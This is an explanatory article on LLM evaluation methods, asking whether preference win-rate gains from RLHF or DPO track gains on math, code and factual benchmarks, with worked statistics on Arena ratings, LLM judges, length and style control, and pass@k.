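# Do pairwise preference win-rate gains predict improvement on tasks with verifiable answers?

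## Preference votes and checkable answers

Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, judge each new version in two main ways. They compare its answers with another model's and count how often people, or an AI model standing in for people, prefer the new version's. This gives a *win rate*, the share of comparisons that the model wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A model that wins 55 comparisons out of 100, ties 10 and loses 35 has a win rate of 60%. Developers also test the new version on *verifiable tasks*, which are problems in mathematics, programming and factual knowledge whose answers a program can check. The share it gets right is its *verifiable score*.

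If a developer tunes a model on people's preferences and its win rate rises, should the developer expect its score on tasks with verifiable answers to rise too? If so, this inexpensive comparison could replace much other testing. If not, a company that trusts the win rate may release a model that people like better but that gets more answers wrong.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

Developers start with a *base model*, a network trained to predict the next word across a huge body of text. As they train it further, they save copies called *checkpoints*. The checkpoints from one base model form a *lineage*.

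The first step after training the base model is usually *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This practice follows OpenAI's InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts.

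The next step is *preference tuning*. Ouyang and colleagues had contracted labellers rank several answers to the same prompt, then used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts how much a labeller would like the answer, as a numerical score. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, because the reward model's scores are accurate only for answers like the ones it learned from.

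Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, needs only pairs of answers to a prompt $x$, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$), and for each pair it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

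Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the starting checkpoint, $\sigma$ is the logistic function (which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1), and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from that checkpoint. Training raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with the largest updates on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The formula has no term for the labeller's reasons, so it treats a pair in which the winner was correct the same way as a pair in which the winner merely had tidier headings.

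A more recent step, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, gives the model a fixed reward when a check confirms its answer and nothing otherwise. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, applied it to mathematics and to instructions that a program can verify, such as a required number of paragraphs. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 at three model sizes and trained with SFT, then DPO, then verifiable rewards, publishing the checkpoint from every stage. Tülu 3 is a convenient real example because only preference tuning separates the SFT checkpoint from the DPO checkpoint, so the later verifiable rewards can't have caused a change between those two.

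### One question, marked three ways

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes two chatbots' answers to the question "How many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10?" The first correctly gives 19 in one sentence. The second works through two cases and correctly finds −15 < x < 5, but then starts listing the integers from −14 to 4 and miscounts them as 20. Suppose the short answer came from an SFT checkpoint and the long one from a later, preference-tuned checkpoint in the same lineage.

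On Arena, a public website for comparing models, a visitor types a prompt, reads two answers side by side, and votes for the left one, the right one, a tie, or both bad. The platform picks the two models and shows their names only after the vote, so, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, nobody can vote on reputation. However, voters have no answer key. Some will count the integers themselves, while others will choose the answer that shows its working.

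In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked graduate students to judge a random sample of the site's comparisons again, blind, and to check facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison. Ordinary voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on another. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

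An *LLM judge* is a language model instructed to say which of two answers is better. In the example from Zheng and colleagues, the judge was GPT-4, which was told to solve the problem independently before comparing the answers. It repeated the long answer's working, including the miscount, and chose 20. When given only the question, GPT-4 answers 19.

Last comes the marking. A scoring script pulls the final number out of each answer and compares it with the reference answer, 19. The short answer gets the point. (Had the script insisted on a closing line such as "Answer: 19", it might have marked the short answer wrong for lacking one. That is a *format failure*, a right answer that the scoring program could not read.)

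On this prompt, the judge prefers the later checkpoint's answer, and some voters probably would too, but the answer is marked wrong. A *divergence* occurs when, on average over a whole test, either the win rate or a verifiable score rises while the other stays flat or falls.

Written as averages, the two measures differ in one term. For prompts $x$, the model's answers $y$ and an opponent's answers $y_0$:

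$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,y_0}\big[\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

$$\text{verifiable score} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y \text{ is correct for } x\}\big]$$

Correctness can affect win rate only through the judge's preferences. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that win rate, along with versions that rescale the preference probability, is the only measure that follows the recorded preferences and weights prompts and answers by how often they occur. Any other measure needs an assumption from outside the preference data, and a reference answer also comes from outside that data.

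### The main instruments

Most published evidence on the question comes from a fairly small set of tests. The sizes given for the versioned tests below and for AA-Omniscience are those used in an October 2026 experiment where AI agents trained chat models on their own (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *RSI Arena*).

| Instrument | What it contains | What settles the result |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Whatever visitors type | A visitor's blind vote |
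| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 fixed instructions | GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 504 difficult English prompts from real users | An LLM judge |
| WildBench v2 | 1,022 requests from real users | An LLM judge |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | The final number |
| AIME 2026 | 30 problems from a US mathematics competition | The final integer |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 175 programming problems | Running the code against tests |
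| GPQA Diamond | 198 graduate-level science questions | The letter of the chosen option |
| PopQA, AA-Omniscience | Short factual questions (600 in AA-Omniscience) | A match with the known answer |

Arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It took the name Arena in January 2026, when it reported more than five million monthly users. Chiang and colleagues sorted its prompts into 600 topics, from poetry to medical questions, and the largest made up only about 1% of the total. The site uses the votes to compute an *arena rating* for each model, a score fitted to all the comparisons at once. Huang and colleagues note that since May 2025 the leaderboard has by default applied *style control*, a statistical adjustment that removes the estimated effect of answer length and formatting.

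Arena votes are too slow and expensive to collect for every checkpoint, so developers use LLM judges during training. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo both as the judge and as the *anchor*, the fixed opponent each model is compared with. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) adjusted its win rates for answer length and got a rank correlation of 0.98 with Arena. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that the first version of Arena-Hard reached 98.6% agreement with Arena's rankings at about $20 per evaluation.

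Those figures are impressive but easy to misread, because they compare one measure of preference with another. A judge that shared all the voters' blind spots would agree closely with Arena.

### Levels and gains

A public leaderboard provides evidence on whether, across many unrelated models, the better-liked ones also score higher on verifiable tasks. A developer deciding whether to release a newly tuned checkpoint needs to know whether a model's verifiable score rises when the model becomes better liked. The first question is about *levels* and the second is about *gains*, where a gain is the change in a score from one checkpoint to a later one in the same lineage.

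Even if models with higher preference win rates also score higher on tasks with verifiable answers, that doesn't show that raising a model's win rate will raise its score. Unrelated models also differ in size, training data and computing power, and a bigger model with better training data tends both to write clearer explanations and to solve more equations. Preference tuning leaves the size and original training data unchanged. It changes how the model uses what it has already learned: how long it goes on, how it lays out an answer, whether it guesses or declines, and perhaps how carefully it checks its arithmetic. Only some of those changes produce more right answers.

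Suppose the SFT checkpoints of three lineages have win rates of 30%, 50% and 70% against a common anchor, and verifiable scores of 40%, 60% and 80%. Preference tuning then adds ten points to each win rate and takes one point off each verifiable score. Across all six checkpoints, win rate and verifiable score have a correlation of about 0.95, so anyone looking at the leaderboard would conclude that votes track accuracy, even though preference tuning lowered the verifiable score in every lineage.

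Real data can show a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues studied ten models tuned from the same base. Across the models, benchmark progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, but the changes in these two measures after a further round of tuning had a rank correlation of −0.19.

### Why a link seemed likely

It was still reasonable to expect gains in preference win rate to accompany gains on tasks with verifiable answers. People generally want correct answers, and the standard instructions that Zheng and colleagues wrote for LLM judges include accuracy among the criteria, along with helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. Pairwise comparisons also reflect differences in skill when the prompt requires it. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge an older GPT-4 against Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics.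 GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and only 53% on film recommendations, where the weaker model could do about as well. However, the two models were unrelated, so this result shows a difference in their skill levels, not the effect of improving a model.

InstructGPT is an early example of a model compared with its own base model, in this case GPT-3. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and made things up about half as often (21% against 41%) on tasks that required it to stick to a supplied text. The comparison spans both SFT and preference tuning, so the improvement in truthfulness can't be attributed to either one, though in 2022 it was reasonable to infer from these results that training on preferences made models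 more accurate. Ouyang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public datasets, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing in more pretraining.

A year later, Zheng and colleagues wrote that users strongly preferred tuned chat models to their base models, while standard benchmarks barely distinguished between the two. Their examples were MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and HELM, a broad suite of benchmarks. They argued that such tests measure core capability on a narrow set of tasks and miss what people value in open-ended conversation.

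"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" reports results for LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and for versions of it called Vicuna, which were fine-tuned on people's conversations with ChatGPT. This was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with no preference tuning, and GPT-4's scores out of 10 on MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, stand in for a win rate. The base model scored 2.74 on MT-bench and 35.2 on MMLU. Tuning on just 3,000 selected conversations raised the MT-bench score to 5.95 but MMLU only to 37.3. Tuning on the full collection raised MMLU to 47.1, almost ten points higher than with the selected conversations, but the MT-bench score was practically the same at 6.00.

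## How to measure a win-rate gain

Suppose a developer has two checkpoints of the same model, one saved after SFT and one after preference tuning, and wants to know how much more people like the second. The developer has to choose prompts, an anchor and a judge, collect verdicts, convert them into a win rate with an uncertainty interval, and decide whether to adjust for length and formatting. A careless choice at any of these steps can create an apparent gain of several points or hide a real one.

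### Prompts, anchor and judge

Arena-Hard is a useful example because many developers have copied its pipeline. Arena-Hard's developers started with 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, according to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then scored each prompt from 0 to 7, with one point for each of seven qualities such as specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. "Yo, what up my brother" scores 0. The developers dropped prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5, then drew two prompts from each of 250 topics to get 500.

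Arena-Hard uses heavily filtered prompts because a weak chatbot can return a greeting as well as a strong one, so easy prompts mostly add noise. Rankings of 20 models on two random sets of 500 unfiltered prompts had rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.73 with Arena's ranking, compared with 0.95 for the filtered set. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) replaced the Arena-Hard prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking hardly changed. That raises some doubt about using the ranking to judge coding ability.

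Each model under test answers all 500 prompts, and the judge compares its answers with those of the anchor, an early version of GPT-4. The judge (GPT-4 Turbo by default) writes its own solution first and then gives a verdict on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It judges every pair twice, once in each order, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model. The pipeline fits a rating model to the verdicts and converts the result to a win rate against the anchor. To get an interval, it *bootstraps* the verdicts, which means it repeatedly draws a new set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the win rate to see how much it varies. For models in the middle of the published table, the 95% interval extends about 2 to 3 points each way.

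### Answer order and ties

Judging each pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of judgments, but a verdict from a single order can be unreliable. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) had GPT-4o judge each pair twice, swapping the answers' positions the second time. The two verdicts disagreed on 58.3% of AlpacaEval instances and 50.7% of Arena-Hard instances. Liu and colleagues suspect that in many of these cases the answers were too similar to tell apart, or the judge was guessing. Two checkpoints from the same lineage will often produce similar answers, so a developer who compares them directly should expect many such disagreements.

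If the judge sees each pair in both orders and its preference changes with the order, the pair counts as one win and one loss, which is the same as a tie. AlpacaEval randomises the order instead, which stops position from favouring either model on average but doesn't remove the noise that position adds. Human voters normally see a pair only once, so the analyst can add a term for position to the rating model, as *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) does.

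Both checkpoints need the same rule for ties. A model with 45% wins, 20% ties and 35% losses has a win rate of 55% if ties count as half a win and 56.25% if the analyst drops them. Huang and colleagues, whose ratings follow Arena's method, also count a "both are bad" vote as half a win. A prompt that both models got wrong then counts the same as one that both got right, so the win rate loses information about correctness.

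### The win rate and its error

Without ties, a win rate $\hat w$ measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error (the typical distance between the measured value and the one that an endless supply of similar prompts would give) of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat w(1-\hat w)}{n}}$$

For a win rate of 55% on 500 prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 / 500} = 0.022$, or 2.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 50.6% to 59.4%, so the model is probably better liked than the anchor, but perhaps only barely. Ties reduce the standard error slightly, because each counts as half a win, which is close to the average. With 20% ties, as in the example above, it falls to 2.0 points.

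Here $n$ is the number of prompts. Treating Arena-Hard's 1,000 verdicts as independent observations would give a standard error of 1.6 points, which is too small because the two verdicts on each prompt concern the same pair of answers. For the same reason, a bootstrap should resample prompts, keeping both verdicts on each prompt together.

The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. Using more prompts won't correct a judge's bias, and the formula doesn't adjust for a developer testing twenty checkpoints and reporting the best.

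### Rating points

Arena ratings come from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model $i$ a single number $R_i$ and assumes that the gap between two models' numbers fixes how often one beats the other:

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

With results from many pairs, a program searches for the ratings that make those results most probable. Only gaps between ratings have a meaning, so a leaderboard can put its average at 1,000 or anywhere else. A gap of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%. To go the other way, from a win rate $w$ to a gap, use

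$$R_i - R_j = 400 \log_{10} \frac{w}{1-w}$$

A win rate of 55% corresponds to about 35 Elo points, and its interval of 50.6% to 59.4% corresponds to about 4 to 66 points.

Converting win rates to Elo matters when the checkpoints aren't close to the anchor's level. A rise from 50% to 55% is a gain of 35 Elo points, but a rise from 85% to 90% is a gain of 80, because the model had far fewer losses left to turn into wins. The standard error also grows, from about 16 points at a 50% win rate to about 26 at 90% on 500 prompts.

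Ranks are a poor measure of a gain because a model's rank also depends on which other models are on the list. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, which is the range from the best to the worst position that all the models' confidence intervals allow.

### Comparing two checkpoints prompt by prompt

Now suppose the SFT checkpoint wins 50% against the anchor and the preference-tuned checkpoint wins 55%, on the same 500 prompts. If the two results were independent, the error of the difference would combine both errors:

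$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{500} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{500}} \approx 0.032$$

The 95% interval for the 5-point gain would run from about −1 to 11 points, so the developer couldn't rule out that preference tuning had no effect on the win rate.

However, the results aren't independent. Some prompts suit the anchor and both checkpoints lose on them, while on others both win. Those prompts add nothing to the difference, and neither should their noise. What counts is how often the verdict changes from one checkpoint to the other. Suppose the results look like this:

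| | Tuned checkpoint beats the anchor | Tuned checkpoint loses to the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| **SFT checkpoint beats the anchor** | 215 prompts | 35 prompts |
| **SFT checkpoint loses to the anchor** | 60 prompts | 190 prompts |

The totals are still 250 wins and 275 wins. The verdict changed on 95 prompts, in the tuned checkpoint's favour on $b = 60$ of them and against it on $c = 35$. The standard error of the difference is now

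$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{93.75}}{500} \approx 0.019$$

The interval runs from about 1.2 to 8.8 points, which excludes zero. If the verdict had changed on 225 prompts, 125 one way and 100 the other, the interval would have been about −0.9 to 10.9, which includes zero. Two developers could therefore publish the same win rates, 50% and 55%, with good evidence of a gain in the first case and very little in the second. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the developer releases the verdicts for each prompt, or at least the number that changed.

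*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many prompts such a comparison needs. A prompt counts as informative if the judge gives the two models different verdicts against the anchor. If one model does better on 55% of the informative prompts, a developer needs 617 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Only 45% to 61% of prompts were informative, depending on the anchor, so the full test needs between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts. The version of Arena-Hard v2 used in the paper has 750. Detecting a larger difference takes far fewer prompts, and 67 informative ones are enough if one model does better on 65% of them. In the table's example, one model did better on 63% of 95 informative prompts.

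A test that also uses the strength of each verdict needs fewer prompts. In simulations with an average anchor, it needed 930 instead of 1,143, which is still more than the benchmark has.

A developer comparing only two checkpoints can skip the anchor and have the judge compare them directly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend this for up to three models, since comparing every pair among three takes no more verdicts than comparing each with an outside anchor. Anchors are worth using when a developer wants to place a dozen checkpoints on one scale.

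### How far the anchor and judge change a ranking

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor for the others and repeated this with five open-weight judges, for more than 850,000 comparisons. They measured agreement with Arena's human ranking by Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

When the judges compared every pair of models directly, without an anchor, the best judge had a τ of 0.51 and the worst 0.33, which means they ordered about 76% and 67% of pairs as Arena's voters did. The choice of anchor mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. The gap in τ between the best and worst anchor ranged from 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. With GPT-OSS 20B as the judge, a bad anchor cut the share of correctly ordered pairs from 75% to 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

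These figures are much lower than the correlations of about 0.98 that made LLM-judge benchmarks popular in 2024. Part of the difference comes from the choice of statistic. On the original Arena-Hard, the agreement between the same two rankings was 0.93 by the usual rank correlation and 0.80 by Kendall's τ. That gap is too small to explain a drop from 0.98 to 0.5, so high agreement on one set of models evidently doesn't necessarily carry over to the next.

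The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so with o3 as the anchor, those prompts could not help rank the others. AlpacaEval 2 also uses a strong anchor, GPT-4 Turbo, which topped its length-controlled leaderboard in March 2024. For comparing checkpoints from one lineage, the sensible anchor is a model of about the same ability. Finding one takes few prompts, because with eight or more models, estimates of each anchor's informativeness from just ten prompts correlated above 0.91 with estimates from the full set.

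In a separate check with a single judge, Feuer and colleagues also found that the anchor was among the most influential choices, along with the wording of the judge's instructions.

A judge model can also favour models from its own developer. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models 0.6 places higher on average than human voters did, and Anthropic's 0.8 places lower. When its judgments were pooled with those of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's models ranked 0.4 places lower than in the human ranking and Anthropic's 0.4 higher, and the rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.93 to 0.97. A fixed bias towards one company's models should largely cancel when a developer compares two checkpoints from the same lineage, but not if preference tuning has moved the model towards what the judge prefers.

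### Adjusting for length

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, and preference tuning tends to produce them. Dubois and colleagues showed how easily length can inflate a score. GPT-4 Turbo has a win rate of 50% on AlpacaEval 2 by definition, since it is the baseline. When they told the same model to be as concise as possible, its win rate fell to 22.9%, and when they asked it for as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3%.

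Their remedy was to estimate what the win rate would be if the model's answers and the anchor's were equally long. They model the chance that the judge prefers model $m$ to the anchor $b$ on prompt $x$ as

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\text{sd}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms stand for general strength. In the middle term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $\phi_m$ is how much the judge's verdicts on this model depend on the difference in length. The tanh function levels off, so once one answer is much longer than the other, extra length has little further effect. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the prompt's difficulty for the anchor, and the $\psi$ terms allow difficulty to affect models differently.

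They estimate the difficulties once, from all the models together, then fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change old scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted chance of winning over all 805 prompts. The result is the *length-controlled win rate*, which narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%.

The corrected win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length. Claude 2.1 scored 18.2% with the concise instruction and 30.3% with the detailed one. The correction may have been too weak, or the detailed answers may have been more useful. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations because its only measure of answer quality is the judge's verdict. It also doesn't correct for the judge's preference for lists and for its own style of writing.

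The length adjustment can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the anchor's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted win rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length. Penalizing large values of $\phi_m$ lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

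Length adjustment is probably also less reliable for preference-tuned checkpoints. The regression estimates the effect of length from how the length difference varies across prompts. If a tuned checkpoint writes twice as much as the anchor on almost every prompt, few pairs of answers have equal length, and the adjusted win rate depends heavily on the form the regression assumes for the length effect. Developers should at least report the average length of each checkpoint's answers next to both the raw and adjusted win rates.

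### Adjusting for formatting

Arena's *style control* uses the same idea on human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes four features of each answer: its length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of list items, headers and bold passages. For each feature $f$, the method takes the normalised difference between answers A and B:

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, and answers of 520 and 500 tokens by only 0.02, though both pairs are 20 tokens apart. After rescaling the differences to a common spread, the method adds them to the Bradley–Terry model:

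$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's rating on a different scale, each $z$ is a rescaled style difference, and each $\gamma$ is the weight voters appear to give that difference. The program fits the ratings and weights together.

In the 2024 votes, length had a weight of 0.249, lists 0.031, headers 0.024 and bold text 0.019. At that weight for length, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time between otherwise equal models. This is equivalent to about 43 rating points, more than the whole gain in the worked example. With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

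The weights depend on the votes used to fit them. In 2026, Huang and colleagues fitted the same four features to two rounds of their own votes and got weights for lists of 0.29 and 0.22, many times Arena's old figure.

Style control can also be applied to an LLM judge's verdicts, as in a test on Arena-Hard. Llama 3.1 70B scored 44.5% with no special instruction and 53.5% when told to explain everything in as much detail as possible. After style control, the scores were 41.7% and 39.8%, so asking for detail no longer raised the score. But when the model was told to use as much formatting as possible, style control lowered its score from 44.9% to 34.9%, well below the plain model's 41.7%. Either the heavy formatting made the answers worse or style control overcorrected for it, and the verdicts alone don't show which.

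LMSYS acknowledges the main weakness of the analysis, which is that it is observational. A model that works through a problem before answering writes more and is more often right. If voters prefer its answers because they are right, the regression may attribute some of that preference to length and remove it. The adjusted figure would then leave out part of the link between preference gains and correct answers. This is a good reason to report both the raw and adjusted figures and to treat neither as the true one.

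Style control also misses any feature it doesn't include. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and how positive an answer sounds, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival arena, also adjusts for loading time. None of these adjustments would remove the effect of a confident tone, flattery or a convincing but false explanation.

### Ratings for near-copies

Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's and B's results against C determine how often A beats B, even if nobody has ever compared A with B. Choice theorists have doubted this since 1960, when the economist Gérard Debreu gave the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. A choice between a recording and something quite different is a matter of taste. Two recordings of one piece differ only in a few details, so the better one wins more often than their results against other options would suggest.

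Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found this pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes. They let the rating gap between related models count for more or less than usual, by fitting a multiplier $k$:

$$\log \frac{\Pr(i \text{ beats } j)}{\Pr(j \text{ beats } i)} = k\,(\beta_i - \beta_j)$$

If Bradley–Terry held, $k$ would be 1 for every pair. With ties left out, it was 1.37 for versions of one model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Voters also called ties more often between versions of one model (44%) than between unrelated models (35%). So voters often can't tell near-copies apart, but when they do choose, they favor one model more consistently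 than Bradley–Terry predicts.

The distortion is modest for small gains. A multiplier of 1.37 turns an expected 55% into 57%. Counting ties as half a win, as Arena does, reduces the multiplier to 1.19. The estimate for versions also comes from only 17 pairs, and in a smaller set of votes from 2025 the multiplier was 1.23, with an interval that included 1. Still, two checkpoints that differ only by preference tuning are likely to be at least as similar as two dated releases of a commercial model, and this is the comparison a developer cares about.

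In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, ratings built from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off the true win rate between two versions, however many votes they added. About 260 direct votes between the two versions gave the win rate to within 3 points, and that error keeps shrinking as votes accumulate. More generally, Frauen and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry ratings can be biased whenever the model's assumptions fail, for instance when A tends to beat B, B beats C and C beats A. An average win rate doesn't need those assumptions. For two versions, it is the share of direct comparisons that the newer one wins.

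## How to measure a gain on verifiable tasks

The same developer now wants to know whether the preference-tuned checkpoint gets more answers right than the SFT checkpoint. Unlike measuring preference, this doesn't require votes, but the scores also depend on the marking rule, the choice of questions and the settings under which the model answers. Any of these can change the score in a way that looks like a change in skill.

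### Marking an answer

In mathematics, the scoring program has to put each answer in a standard form before comparing it with the reference, or "1/2" and "0.5" would count as different answers. AIME mostly avoids this problem because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which also makes lucky guesses rare. On GPQA Diamond, guessing at random among the four options scores 25% on average. Huang and colleagues asked each question with the options in eight different orders, so that a model gains nothing by favouring one letter. This produces 1,584 answers per model, but they cover only 198 questions.

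The simplest rule for factual questions gives a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so a wrong guess costs no more than declining to answer. Users may well disagree, and some tests therefore subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for each wrong answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{right} - \lambda \times \text{wrong}}{\text{questions}}$$

Suppose the SFT checkpoint answers 100 questions and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. The tuned checkpoint declines 50 of them and gets 35 right and 15 wrong. Its accuracy is 5 points lower, but with $\lambda = 1$ its score is +20%, compared with −20% for the SFT checkpoint. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or 50% for $\lambda = 1$. It's best to report how many questions each checkpoint got right, got wrong and declined, so readers can calculate the score for whatever penalty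 they think fair.

AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers, which can produce odd results. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a base model scored −56.7, higher than the −72.5 scored by NVIDIA's tuned version of it. The base model rarely gives coherent answers, which probably helped its score.

### Code and pass@k

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested each program with *unit tests*, which run it on an input and check the output. Comparing a program with a reference solution line by line doesn't work, because many different programs do the same job. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a program must pass every test to count as correct.

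A wrong program can pass the seven or eight tests HumanEval has for each problem. A later version, HumanEval+, lets far fewer wrong programs through. It adds about 764 tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

The usual measure for code is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it, the developer generates $n$ attempts per problem, counts the $c$ correct ones, and averages over problems:

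$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If 3 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is $1 - 21/252$, or 92%.

Chen and colleagues show that computing $1-(1-\hat p)^k$ from the observed success rate $\hat p$ gives a biased estimate of pass@k. If a model solves a problem half the time, its true pass@2 is 75%. Two attempts will yield no, one or two correct programs with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The biased estimate is 0%, 75% or 100% in these cases, which averages 62.5%. The formula above gives 0%, 100% or 100%, which averages 75%.

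Pass@1 is the right score to compare with a win rate, because a voter or judge sees one answer from each model. The number of attempts allowed per problem, $k$, greatly affects the score. Codex, the model Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Reaching 70.2% requires someone who already has the tests to pick out the program that works.

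A large $k$ can still help show what kind of gain a model has made. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6%, but its pass@64 stayed at 90.0%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but there is no sign that it could solve new ones.

### How noisy a score is

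Each AIME question is worth 3.3 points because there are only 30. A model that answers each question once can easily get two or three more or fewer right on a second run, with no change in its weights.

The Qwen team deals with this by sampling 64 answers to each AIME question and averaging. This removes most of the noise from sampling, but not the luck of which questions the examiners set. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a question, and $p$ varies between questions, the standard error of its score on $N$ questions with $m$ samples each is

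$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(p) + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{m}\right)}$$

where the bar means an average over questions. Suppose a model solves half the AIME questions 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Sampling noise is 7.1 points with one sample per question and 0.9 points with 64. The luck of the questions contributes 5.5 points in both cases. Even with 64 samples, the 95% interval around the model's score of 60% runs from about 49% to 71%.

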